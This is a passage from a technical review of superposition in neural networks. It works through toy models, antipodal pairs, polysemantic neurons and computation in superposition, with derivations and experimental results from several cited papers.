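Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair. The single hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and with zero biases the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, with values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. For two independent uniform values, the smaller one has a mean square of 1/6. Two such errors, on the fraction p² of inputs where both features are active, cost

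p²/3.

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing has the lower loss below that value. At p = 0.1, ignoring a feature gives a loss of 0.031 and sharing gives 0.0033. At p = 0.01, the losses are 0.0033 and 0.000033. Sharing does better when features are rare because it fails only when both features occur, while ignoring a feature causes an error whenever that feature occurs.

The argument also holds for larger networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* starts from any network that gives each of D features its own dimension, then adds one more feature in the direction opposite an existing one. The gain is proportional to p and the added error to p², so if features are rare enough and outnumber the dimensions, giving every stored feature its own dimension is never optimal.

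The same calculation separates the effect of rarity from that of the size of active values. For any distribution of nonnegative active values v, ignoring a feature gives an expected squared error of pE[v²] − p²E[v]². The pair has an expected squared error of 2p²E[m²], where m is the smaller of two independent active values.

| Active values | Ignoring one feature | Antipodal pair | Pair's cost relative to ignoring, p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Pair is better when |
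|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | p − p² | 2p² | 22% | 2.0% | p < 1/3 |
| Uniform on (0, 1) | p/3 − p²/4 | p²/3 | 11% | 1.0% | p < 4/7 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2p − p² | p² | 5% | 0.5% | p < 1 |

Exponential values favour the pair because two large values seldom occur together, and when they do, only the smaller one is lost. At a fixed p, the heavier tail reduces the pair's relative loss by a constant factor, while making features ten times rarer reduces it roughly tenfold. The quadratic network's threshold of κ = 3 does not apply here, since κ is about 1.5, 2.1 and 9 at the three crossovers.

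These comparisons involve two candidate solutions, but training can find others. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly, without biases. When features are dense and both important, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the two features point in the same direction and each output is their average. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for ignoring one feature when a bias is available, so features can share a dimension even when the readout cannot separate them.

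McGrath also found that the best weights can differ somewhat from 1 and −1. Without biases, lengthening the two opposite directions moves the crossover from 0.57 to about 0.58. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two minima, so a network can settle in the worse one.

### What the trained networks did

Elhage and colleagues first trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity (p = 0.2), it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs and left out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

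Unlike the pairs, a pentagon has some positive overlap, because each feature has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When features are equally important and each input has one active feature, two pairs and an ignored feature have an average loss of 0.067. A pentagon with zero biases is barely better, at 0.064, but setting the biases to −0.2 and each ‖wᵢ‖² to 1.2 reduces its loss to 0.018. The bias therefore makes the pentagon worthwhile. When several features are active, each feature in a pentagon can receive interference from four others instead of one, which helps to explain why the pentagon appears only at higher sparsity.

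The two-feature experiment varied p from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has regions where the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair. It broadly matches a diagram calculated from those three candidates.

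The calculated boundary is easy to derive. If the less important feature has relative importance I, ignoring it costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

When I = 0.1, this requires p below 0.16. When p = 0.01, a feature is worth storing even if it has only 0.5% of the other's importance.

The boundary formula also helps explain a larger experiment, with 20 features in five dimensions, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network kept only the top five features, even at p = 0.001. The ReLU network did the same with dense features, but as p fell it began to store others, starting with antipodal pairs among the less important features. The most important features were the last to share dimensions, and at high sparsity every feature shared. By the formula, the fifth and sixth features should pair up once p falls below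 about 0.51, but the first and tenth only below about 0.07, because interference with a highly important feature adds a lot to the loss and representing a minor one reduces it only a little. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

In an experiment with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions the network used per stored feature fell in steps as sparsity rose. It stayed near 1, then near 1/2 over a wide range, where the features formed antipodal pairs. A possible geometric reason for the second plateau is that at most 2D directions in D dimensions can avoid positive overlap with one another. Beyond two features per dimension, some interference on one-feature inputs is positive, so the network has to start using negative biases.

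Within that overall curve, individual features clustered at other fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes are partly specific to the toy model. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since classified them mathematically, starting from the evenly spread groups of features that use a network's full capacity. Their theory does not predict which shape appears at a given p.

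Other researchers reproduced the main experiments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and McGrath both repeated the basic training runs and the phase diagrams. Sachan found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the boundary positions are specific to the ReLU.

### How much of the effect comes from the readout

The encoder in this model is linear with or without a ReLU in the readout, so one can change the readout and keep the stored code fixed. Shi and colleagues do this for an antipodal pair whose features are always 1 when active. The best linear readout of x₁ − x₂ explains exactly half of each feature's variance at every p, because the other feature contributes half the variance of the stored number. A different linear code could raise the explained fraction for one feature, but the two fractions can never add up to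 more than 1.

With a ReLU, the unexplained fraction is p/(1 − p), which is 11% at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01, so the readout approaches full recovery of both features as they become rarer. Above p = 1/3, the ReLU readout is worse than the linear one because the features are too often active together.

The readout also matters in the sign-unit network of Kögler and colleagues, where making Gaussian features rarer changed nothing. They prove that adding a denoising function to the network's linear readout lowers the loss, and that a suitable multi-layer readout lowers it further.

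Whether a network needs a nonlinearity also depends on the loss. In a forum post on *alternative models of superposition*, Zephaniah Roe and Rick Goldstein (2025) trained a fully linear network with 100 features and two dimensions, but scored it on only one target feature per input. In one run, 31 of the features got their own recognisable direction, meaning that when only that feature was active, its output was the largest. A commenter objected that this scoring makes the task much easier, because it doesn't penalise false readings on inactive features. This also explains why the network didn't need a ReLU, which is useful mainly for suppressing those false readings.

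The nonlinearity doesn't have to be a ReLU. Antipodal pairs work only because the features are never negative. If they could be, h = −1 might mean that feature 1 is −1 or that feature 2 is +1. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies features that are equally likely to be positive or negative, with a readout that raises each value to an odd power q. Cubing, for example, leaves 1 unchanged and turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001.

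A network's performance can be measured by how much of the loss it removes compared with always predicting zero. Suppose the network has D dimensions and each feature is active with probability p. If the readout is linear, or if the features do not overlap, the network can remove at most an amount of order pD. If the features overlap and the readout raises its input to the power q, the network can remove an amount of order pD^q, provided that p is at most about 1/D^q and there are more than D^q features. With D = 10 and a cubic readout, the network does as well as if it had 1,000 dimensions, up to a constant factor. At that sparsity, though, 1,000 features produce on average no more than about one active feature per input. For more common features, the proved upper and lower bounds no longer match, and numerical experiments with 6,000 features did not settle how much loss the network can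 remove.

### Large networks

In a network with thousands of features, dozens may be active on a typical input even when each is rare, so inputs with a single active feature no longer dominate the loss. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) solved this case for identical features, using a version of the model in which the readout has its own matrix.

In experiments, large trained networks treated all features in nearly the same way. In a network with N = 512 features, each active with probability p = 0.045, each feature's weight on its own output was about 1.29 and each bias was about −0.18. The interference on any one output is the sum of many small contributions, so it behaves like Gaussian noise. When p is small and N is much larger than the number of dimensions D, the lowest possible variance of this noise is about Np/(3D), which is one third of the average number of active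 features per dimension.

Nearly all outputs should be zero on any given input, so the readout's main task is to silence the noise on them. A bias several times larger than the typical noise does this, where "several" grows slowly, like the square root of log(1/p). The same bias distorts the active features, with a squared error of about the noise variance times log(1/p). Only a fraction p of outputs pay that price, which gives a loss per feature of order

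p²(N/D) log(1/p).

Ignoring a feature produces an error of about p/3. The contrast between p and p² therefore still holds in large networks, even though every stored feature now receives interference from many others. Most of the remaining error is in the values of active features, not in identifying which features are active. Cowsik and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of order p²N/D, ignoring logarithms, for any readout that processes each output separately, so replacing the ReLU with another such function cannot change the dependence on p.

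As a check, "The Persian Rug" constructs a set of weights by hand, with the intricate pattern that gave the paper its title. After its two free parameters were tuned, its loss matched that of trained networks. The fine pattern of overlaps hardly matters at this scale, unlike in small networks, where features form pairs and pentagons.

This solution describes networks that store every feature about equally well. *Emergent phases of superposition* asks when that happens, in the original model with 10,000 features. In narrow networks, training split identical features into two groups, storing one group and leaving the other with almost no representation. Even then the network stored more features than it had dimensions. As the width grew, so did the stored group, until it included every feature. The width at which this happens grows in proportion to

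s log(N/s),

where s = Np is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the active values. Well below the critical width the loss is proportional to s, because ignored features dominate it. Well above, it grows as s² apart from a logarithm.

The condition for storing every feature is thus stricter than in the two-feature case, where storing both features was better than ignoring one at any p below 4/7. In a large network, even if each feature is rare, too many can be active on each input for the available width.

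Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the readout can identify which features are active if every active feature has the value 1. When the directions are well spread and the features are independent, it identifies the right set with high probability for up to about D/log N active features on average. A guarantee for every possible combination, including the least favourable, holds only up to about √D. Ignoring constants, these limits are about 720 and 100 active features when D = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000.

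The large-network formulas also bear on whether heavy tails help at fixed p. According to *Emergent phases of superposition*, the cost of storing a feature divided by the cost of ignoring it is roughly

2 · [σᵥ²/(v̄² + σᵥ²)] · (s/D) · log(N/s),

where v̄ and σᵥ² are the mean and variance of its active values. The fraction in square brackets is 1/4 for uniform values starting at zero and 1/2 for exponential ones. More variable active values therefore make sharing relatively more expensive, the reverse of what happens in an antipodal pair. A negative bias subtracts the same amount from every active value, and a longer direction adds an amount proportional to the value, so the two corrections cancel exactly only if all active values are the same. The main experiments behind this formula used only uniform values, and its extension to exponential ones is a prediction. In both the pair and the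 large network, rarer features make sharing cheaper relative to ignoring a feature, but the effect of more variable active values depends on how the features share.

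## From shared dimensions to neurons that respond to several features

The storage model of Elhage and colleagues shows when features share dimensions, but it puts almost no constraint on what single neurons do. Suppose a trained model has the weight matrix W, and let O be any rotation of the hidden space. The model with weights OW gives the same output on every input, because the output depends on the weights only through the product

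(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

Training therefore has no reason to prefer one rotation to another.

Four features can be stored in two dimensions as two antipodal pairs. If the pairs lie along the axes, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each coordinate carries two features. Rotating the pairs by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and each coordinate then carries all four features. The capacities, interference and loss are the same in both cases.

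If D neurons store M features, a neuron responds to at least M/D features on average, because every stored feature has a nonzero weight on at least one neuron. A neuron could respond to as many as M. After a random rotation, every neuron responds to every stored feature, even if there are enough dimensions to store them all without overlap.

The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues has the same freedom, although its neurons apply an activation function. Its output is the squared length of the activation vector, which a rotation preserves. Two neurons that receive a and b produce a² + b². Two neurons that receive (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 produce the same output, because (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = a² + b². The threshold for sharing dimensions is κ = 3. Below it, the best allocation gives each of the D most important features its own dimension, but every neuron could still respond to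 all D of them.

### Why the activation function matters

A ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom to rotate the feature directions. It turns the activation vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), which loses part of the information. Rotating the original vector by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The information the layer preserves therefore depends on how the feature directions lie relative to the neuron axes.

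Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether activation functions cause alignment. The test applied them along axes other than the neurons' own. One of the networks, a small autoencoder for images of handwritten digits, had 24 neurons in its middle layer and applied a tanh function along 48 chosen directions. Bird rotated a cone through the planes defined by pairs of these directions and measured the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre line. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the neuron axes. Bird measured the activations before the tanh, so the clustering came from the learned weights, not from the tanh squashing the values.

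This is good evidence that the activation function makes certain directions special, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence that neurons are monosemantic, because activations for a whole dataset can cluster along an axis even if several kinds of input share it. Bird notes that such alignment suggests one concept per neuron but does not prove it. Other parts of a network could also cause the alignment. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists normalisers, initialisers, regularisers and optimisers among the parts that can single out directions.

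A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) applies to two networks whose activation functions act on each coordinate separately. If the networks' activations agree up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual neurons must also match, up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem assumes that the task is hard enough and that the networks really use their nonlinearities. It rules out an arbitrary rotation between the two networks' activations, but the matching neurons could still be polysemantic in both.

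### Ten features in five neurons

To study neurons directly, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU to their model, on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The model had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Active features again took values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such small models were hard to optimise, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss. The table gives the results by activation probability p.

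| p | Features stored | Monosemantic neurons | Arrangement of the other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 | None left |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | Three features in two neurons |
| 0.15 | 7 | 2 | Five features in three neurons |
| 0.12 | 7 | 1 | Six features in four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | 0 | Eight features in five neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 10 | 0 | Each feature is a pair of neurons |

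As features become rarer, the network stores more of them and has fewer monosemantic neurons. At intermediate sparsity, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons coexist, and the monosemantic ones represent the most important features. The formula for antipodal pairs in the storage model predicts that the fifth and sixth features begin to share a dimension at p ≈ 0.52, so in this example sharing begins at about the same sparsity with or without the hidden ReLU.

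In the storage model, two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, but a single ReLU neuron can't hold such a pair because it outputs zero whenever the feature with the negative weight is active alone. This probably explains why the first arrangement to appear has three features in two neurons. Their directions are roughly (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the first feature activates both neurons and each of the others activates only one.

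In this code, having directions at right angles no longer guarantees that two features won't interfere. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the ReLU sets the negative entry of (1, −1) to zero. Suppose all the directions have length 1, the biases are zero, and only the (1, −1) feature is active, with value 1. The outputs for the (1, −1) and (1, 1) features are then both 0.5. Training has to adjust the lengths and biases to balance errors like this.

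At p = 0.12 and below, the codes represent features with combinations of neurons. At p = 0.12, one of the four polysemantic neurons separates more important features from less important ones. Each more important feature uses a different pair of the other three neurons, and each less important feature uses a different one of the three, which gives three pairs and three single neurons for the six features. Between p = 0.05 and 0.08, the same scheme uses either three neurons or one out of four for each feature, which gives eight combinations for eight features.

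At p = 0.04 and below, each of the ten features has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each neuron responds to four features. Any two features share at most one neuron, so if the weights in each pair are equal, a feature that is active alone produces at most half its own reading on any other output. A negative bias can remove these smaller readings.

The experiment shows that sparser inputs can lead to more polysemantic neurons as well as more sharing of dimensions. However, the lowest-loss model out of 1,000 indicates the best arrangement rather than what a single training run will find, although Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions were often similar. The outside researchers whose replications appear with the paper do not list this experiment among those they replicated.

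Elhage and colleagues make a more serious criticism of their own model. It is trained to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. The ReLU only restricts how the model can encode information, so training bypasses it when possible. If the neurons have biases, training makes them all positive. The input to each neuron then stays above zero, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the output bias can subtract the added constants, which makes the hidden layer effectively linear. Without hidden biases, a model with enough features can get the same effect by averaging over many of them.

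For this reason the researchers removed the biases and kept the model very small. The precise boundaries in the table therefore describe a network that used its activation function only because of these constraints. A network that needs the ReLU to compute new values is a better test.

### How many features each neuron mixes

Scherlis and colleagues connect the geometry of the feature directions to the number of features per neuron. When features use a layer's full capacity, they form groups at right angles to one another, with the features in each group spread evenly. Scherlis and colleagues call these groups "blocks". A feature with its own dimension is a block of one, an antipodal pair is a block of two features in one dimension, and a pentagon is a block of five features in two dimensions.

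If the network has many small blocks, a suitable rotation lets each neuron respond to only a few features. For example, an antipodal pair can lie along one axis, so that a single linear neuron represents only those two features. If all the features form one large block, every neuron mixes many features under any rotation.

A short argument gives a minimum. Consider a block with M features in d dimensions. A neuron ignores a feature only if the feature's direction is at right angles to the neuron's axis. Unless the directions line up in a special way, at most d − 1 of them can be at right angles to any one axis within the block. A neuron that responds to the block at all therefore responds to at least

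M − d + 1

of its features. This is two for an antipodal pair and four for a pentagon. With 60 features in 30 dimensions, thirty antipodal pairs allow every neuron to mix just two features, while one large block forces every neuron to mix at least 31. Each feature can have a capacity of 1/2 in both arrangements, so measuring capacity would not reveal the difference.

The task affects which blocks appear. Equally important features often form many small blocks in the storage model, whereas in the quadratic network all the features that share dimensions usually end up in one large block. Part of the reason is that the capacities in a block must add up to the number of dimensions it occupies, which is a whole number.

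With six features in three dimensions, κ = 9, and one feature half as important as the other five, the best capacities in the quadratic network are about 0.12 for the less important feature and 0.58 for each of the others. Two of the larger capacities add up to 1.15 and three add up to 1.73. Only all six capacities together add up to a whole number, so the features have to form a single block, and each neuron responds to at least four of them.

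If all six features are equally important, three antipodal pairs do as well as a single block, but small differences in importance are enough to keep the pairs from being exactly optimal.

One large block can divide capacity among features in any proportion, but it ties the length of each feature's direction to that feature's capacity. This doesn't hurt the quadratic network, because its best lengths follow the same rule. Small blocks restrict how the network can divide capacity but allow it to scale each block separately. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the storage model benefits from scaling blocks separately.

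They also suggest that changing the architecture to alter the size of the blocks might control how polysemantic neurons are. For that to work, the blocks have to be small, and the activation function has to favor aligning them with the network's neurons. Small blocks may be rare in wide networks, however, because each feature overlaps with many others in the large storage networks that Cowsik and colleagues solved.

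### Neurons that can output only a sign

In the sign-unit network of Kögler and colleagues, sparse inputs can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. When trained on random-sign features at p = 0.3, the network learned a random rotation in which every neuron mixed all the features, although no two features overlapped.

That paper calls p the "sparsity level", although p is the probability that a feature is nonzero. A feature above the paper's critical sparsity level is therefore common, not rare.

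The researchers chose sign units to avoid the problem that Elhage and colleagues had with the hidden ReLU. Smooth activation functions such as tanh are nearly linear close to zero, so an encoder can make its weights very small and behave as if it had no activation function. An encoder with sign units can't do this, because shrinking the weights does not change the sign of a neuron's input.

The earlier condition for dedicated neurons was that the mean absolute value E|x| of a unit-variance feature exceeds √(2/π). This follows from comparing how much a neuron can contribute when it is dedicated to one feature and when it responds to several. A neuron dedicated to feature x outputs only the sign of x, and the best linear readout of that sign explains a fraction (E|x|)² of the feature's variance. For random-sign features, this fraction is p.

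The fraction is low for rare features because the neuron can output only +1 or −1, and neither value indicates that the feature is absent. At p = 0.3, its output is meaningless on 70% of inputs.

A neuron that mixes many features receives a weighted sum of them. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual features, and it is rarely near zero. Its sign explains 2/π, or about 64%, of its variance. Each feature gets only a small part of that from any one neuron, but the parts add up across neurons. In total, a mixed neuron therefore always explains the equivalent of 0.64 of one feature's variance, while a dedicated neuron explains p, so the dedicated neuron is better only when p is above 0.64.

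For sparse Gaussian features, a dedicated neuron contributes 2p/π, which is never more than 2/π, so it is never the better option. The result depends on the mean absolute value rather than kurtosis, because the mean absolute value determines how much we can learn about a feature from the sign alone.

This calculation also shows a limit on where the result applies. The quadratic and storage networks share dimensions because rare features seldom occur together. Here, dedicated neurons do badly because a sign unit outputs a nonzero value even when its feature is absent. A ReLU neuron outputs zero in that case, so it doesn't have this problem.

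Kögler and colleagues found that passing each output through a trained nonlinear function raised the critical p for random-sign features only slightly, from about 0.64 to about 0.67. The function reduces the error for mixed neurons but not for dedicated ones, which have only two possible outputs. Below the threshold, this readout therefore uses the features' sparsity while the neurons remain fully mixed.

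The researchers also trained the network with the linear readout on photographs of dogs. They first transformed the pixels to have equal variances and no correlations, then set some to zero at random. The final error matched the prediction for a random rotation. The theory implies this result because the transformed pixels roughly follow a Laplace distribution, for which E|x| is only 0.71 even without the added zeros. However, the comparison covers only the error, and the "features" are transformed pixels, which need not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture.

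### Kurtosis and localised receptive fields

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* links localised receptive fields to negative excess kurtosis, but its inputs and task differ from those of the toy models.

The inputs are lists of numbers arranged in a ring, like a row of pixels whose ends join. Nearby numbers are correlated, and the network has to distinguish inputs with short-range correlations from those with long-range ones. All positions have the same distribution, so no part of the ring is special at the start.

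The analysis derives an equation for how a single ReLU neuron's weights change early in training. One term amplifies the weights. If the excess kurtosis is negative, this term grows more than proportionally with the weights, so a region where they are slightly larger outgrows the rest and becomes a localised peak. If the excess kurtosis is positive, the term grows less than proportionally, which limits the larger weights and leaves a flat or wavy pattern across the whole ring.

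In simulations with 30 random starting points per setting, the weights were almost always localised when excess kurtosis was negative and spread out when it was positive. The equation correctly predicted the peak's position in 26 of 28 runs. Networks with ten neurons behaved similarly when their output weights were fixed, but when those weights could also change, some neurons did not become localised even with negative excess kurtosis.

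The numbers in the ring are not independent features, and the network has to detect the correlations between them. A neuron with a localised field still responds to several neighbouring positions, so having a localised field does not mean that the neuron is dedicated to one feature.

Kurtosis does not determine whether a neuron becomes localised here either. The analysis proves that, under a mild condition on the correlations, a neuron will not become localised if the inputs follow an elliptical distribution (one whose contours of equal density are ellipses), whatever their kurtosis. Independent component analysis, a method that looks for directions along which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible, produced localised fields from inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, but the neural networks did not.

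The sparse coding of Olshausen and Field also produces localised fields, and it favours heavy tails in the activity of the units. This does not contradict the finding, which concerns the tails of the raw inputs.

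## Neurons that compute on sparse features

In the storage model, the hidden layer is linear and the readout has a ReLU for every feature. A layer inside a larger network usually has to compute something new from its inputs, using only the nonlinearities of its own D neurons. If it applies a nonlinear function to each of N features, and N is larger than D, the features have to share ReLUs as well as dimensions.

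Sharing a ReLU is harder than sharing a dimension because the interference enters before the ReLU acts. Suppose one neuron receives a + b and another receives a − b. Without ReLUs, b cancels when the two outputs are added, leaving 2a. With ReLUs, b does not cancel when a = 0 and b = 1, because the outputs are 1 and 0, which add up to 1 instead of 0.

The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues also computes something from each feature, but it adds all the results into a single number. The networks below must produce a separate output for each result.

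### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature. Active features were uniform between −1 and 1, and the two layers had separate weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Unlike their copying model, this network can't do its task without the hidden ReLU. The simplest circuit uses two neurons per feature, one for each sign:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

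With three features and six neurons, training found exactly this circuit.

The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features a circuit each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the top 20 accounted for about 99% of the total importance. The loss was squared error weighted by importance.

At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at p = 0.03, a small number each mixed many unimportant features. More neurons became polysemantic as p fell further, and at p = 0.001 all were highly polysemantic. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so the feature with the large weight would account for nearly all of a neuron's strongest activations.

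The evidence for sharing here comes from the weights. Comparing losses at different values of p can't show how much sharing helped the network, because changing p also changes the difficulty of the task.

Elhage and colleagues traced how one lightly mixed network handled interference. Suppose a neuron receives 2a − b/2, and the readout adds half of its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If only b is active, at −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5. The output for b is 1, which is correct, and the output for a is off by only 0.25. If only a is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The output for a is 1, which is correct, but the output for b is 4 when it should be 0.

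A second neuron cancels this large error. It also fires when a is positive, and it has a strongly negative weight on the output for b. If that weight is −4 or below, the total for b is zero or less, so the output ReLU returns zero instead of a positive error. The network may then miss b when both features are active. Two pairs of neurons in the network worked this way. A few other weights remained unexplained, though Elhage and colleagues believe they act as small conditional biases.

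### Every pairwise AND

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a shared circuit by hand, instead of finding one by training, and proved that it works. Their features are either 0 or 1, at most s of them are active at once, and the network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute the AND of a single pair as ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), but giving every pair its own neuron takes N(N − 1)/2 neurons for N features.

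In the shared version, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features. It connects to any given feature with probability

q = log²N / √D,

always with weight 1, and it has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if the subset has no active features. To read the AND of features i and j, we average the neurons that connect to both. There are about Dq² = log⁴N of these.

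If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only feature i is active, each neuron should output 0, and it does unless its subset contains another active feature.

The bound s limits how often this happens. Up to s − 1 other features are active, and each belongs to a given neuron's subset with probability q, so at most a fraction sq or so of the neurons misfire. None of them is wrong by more than s. The error in the average is therefore at most of order

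s²q = s² log²N / √D.

If neither feature is active, a neuron misfires only if its subset contains two other active features, and the error is at most of order s³ log⁴N / D.

For a fixed s, the width needed to keep the error below ε grows only as a power of log N. But under the first bound, doubling s requires sixteen times as many neurons. The number of features active on an input therefore matters as well as how rare each one is, as in large storage networks.

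Every neuron in this design is polysemantic, with about Nq features in its subset. Shi and colleagues caution that the result holds for very large N and gives little guidance about practical sizes. With a million features, log₂⁸N is about 25 billion, so if we take the width formula log⁸N/ε² literally, an error of 0.1 requires 2.5 trillion neurons. That is more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair.

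The design also works when the input features overlap, with a width of about √N for fixed s and ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up accumulated errors. A network of width about N^(2/3)s² can then emulate a Boolean circuit of width N on nearly all inputs for which each layer of the circuit has at most s active values.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. Being able to read an AND from a trained layer is therefore weak evidence that training built a circuit for it. Trained networks also don't necessarily use the design's sparse wiring. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a one-layer model of the same problem.

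Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network of fixed depth and precision that can be made to compute any list of T pairwise ANDs by changing only its parameters. They prove that such a network needs at least on the order of √(T log T) neurons, whereas storing T sparse features can take as few as about log T. The bound holds even when only two inputs are active at a time, so extra sparsity cannot remove it. It does not apply to a network built for one fixed set of ANDs, like that of Hänni and colleagues.

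### Fifty neurons and 100 ReLUs

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network to perform more computations than it has neurons, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 100 input features and 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature was active with probability 0.01, and its value was uniform between −1 and 1 when active. They trained the network to output x + ReLU(x) for each feature, using squared error as the loss.

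One neuron is enough to compute the ReLU of one feature, so the obvious solution with 50 neurons computes the ReLUs of 50 features perfectly and ignores those of the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this baseline. It treated all 100 features almost identically, with several neurons contributing to each output. Its outputs were too low, for example about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1.

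This looked like 50 neurons computing 100 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

The advantage came from the architecture. A fixed random matrix mapped the 100 features to directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection added the resulting vector to the neurons' output, and the matrix's transpose read out the features from the sum. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not quite at right angles and typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual path delivered each feature plus a small amount of every other one.

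Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the neurons were therefore learning

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The neurons had to compute the ReLUs and also correct the mixing caused by the residual path.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network first trained with mixing went straight back to the baseline loss when they continued its training without mixing. They also tried random matrices with entries of different typical sizes, and the loss fell as the typical size grew to about 0.03, then rose again.

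The neurons in the original task mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions that M amplified most. A plausible explanation is that mixing makes some combinations of features more valuable than others, so the network does better by using its neurons on the 50 best combinations than on 50 single features. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M alone. It beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network. The full mechanism is unknown. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars.

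Sparsity did affect the neurons in the task with mixing. Networks trained at p of about 0.05 or below spread every feature over several neurons, while those trained at about 0.2 or above mostly gave half the features a neuron each. Someone who varied only p would have seen sparse inputs produce polysemantic neurons and might have concluded that the network was computing extra ReLUs.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). They kept 100 features and 50 neurons and set p = 0.02, so two features were active on average. The network had no biases and no ReLU on its output.

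With squared error, the network learned to compute half the features and ignore the rest. With the fourth power of each error instead, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect. Under squared error, the standard deviation of the error across features was about equal to the mean error, but at every higher exponent it was only 3% to 5% of the mean. These figures varied little across ten random starts.

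In the network trained with a fourth-power loss, each feature strongly activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded strongly to 10 to 12 features. The set of neurons that a feature activated worked as a code for that feature. In every pair of features that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested, moving the first feature's activations onto the second feature's neurons made the second feature's output the largest. The baseline that drops half the features had 28 times this network's fourth-power loss.

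Exactly which features shared a neuron hardly mattered. The researchers built codes by hand in which every feature used five neurons, every neuron served ten features, and any two features shared few neurons. The best of these codes had a loss only 12% above the trained network's.

### Why the loss exponent matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because it penalizes large errors more heavily, so training should favor many small errors over a few large ones. A calculation for inputs with one active feature explains why the change happens just above 2.

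Suppose we activate each of the N features in turn with value 1. A linear readout confines the outputs to at most D dimensions, whatever the neurons compute, so the total squared error is at least N − D, the same minimum as for linear reconstruction. On these inputs, sharing neurons among features can therefore match the error of representing D features and dropping the rest, but can't reduce it.

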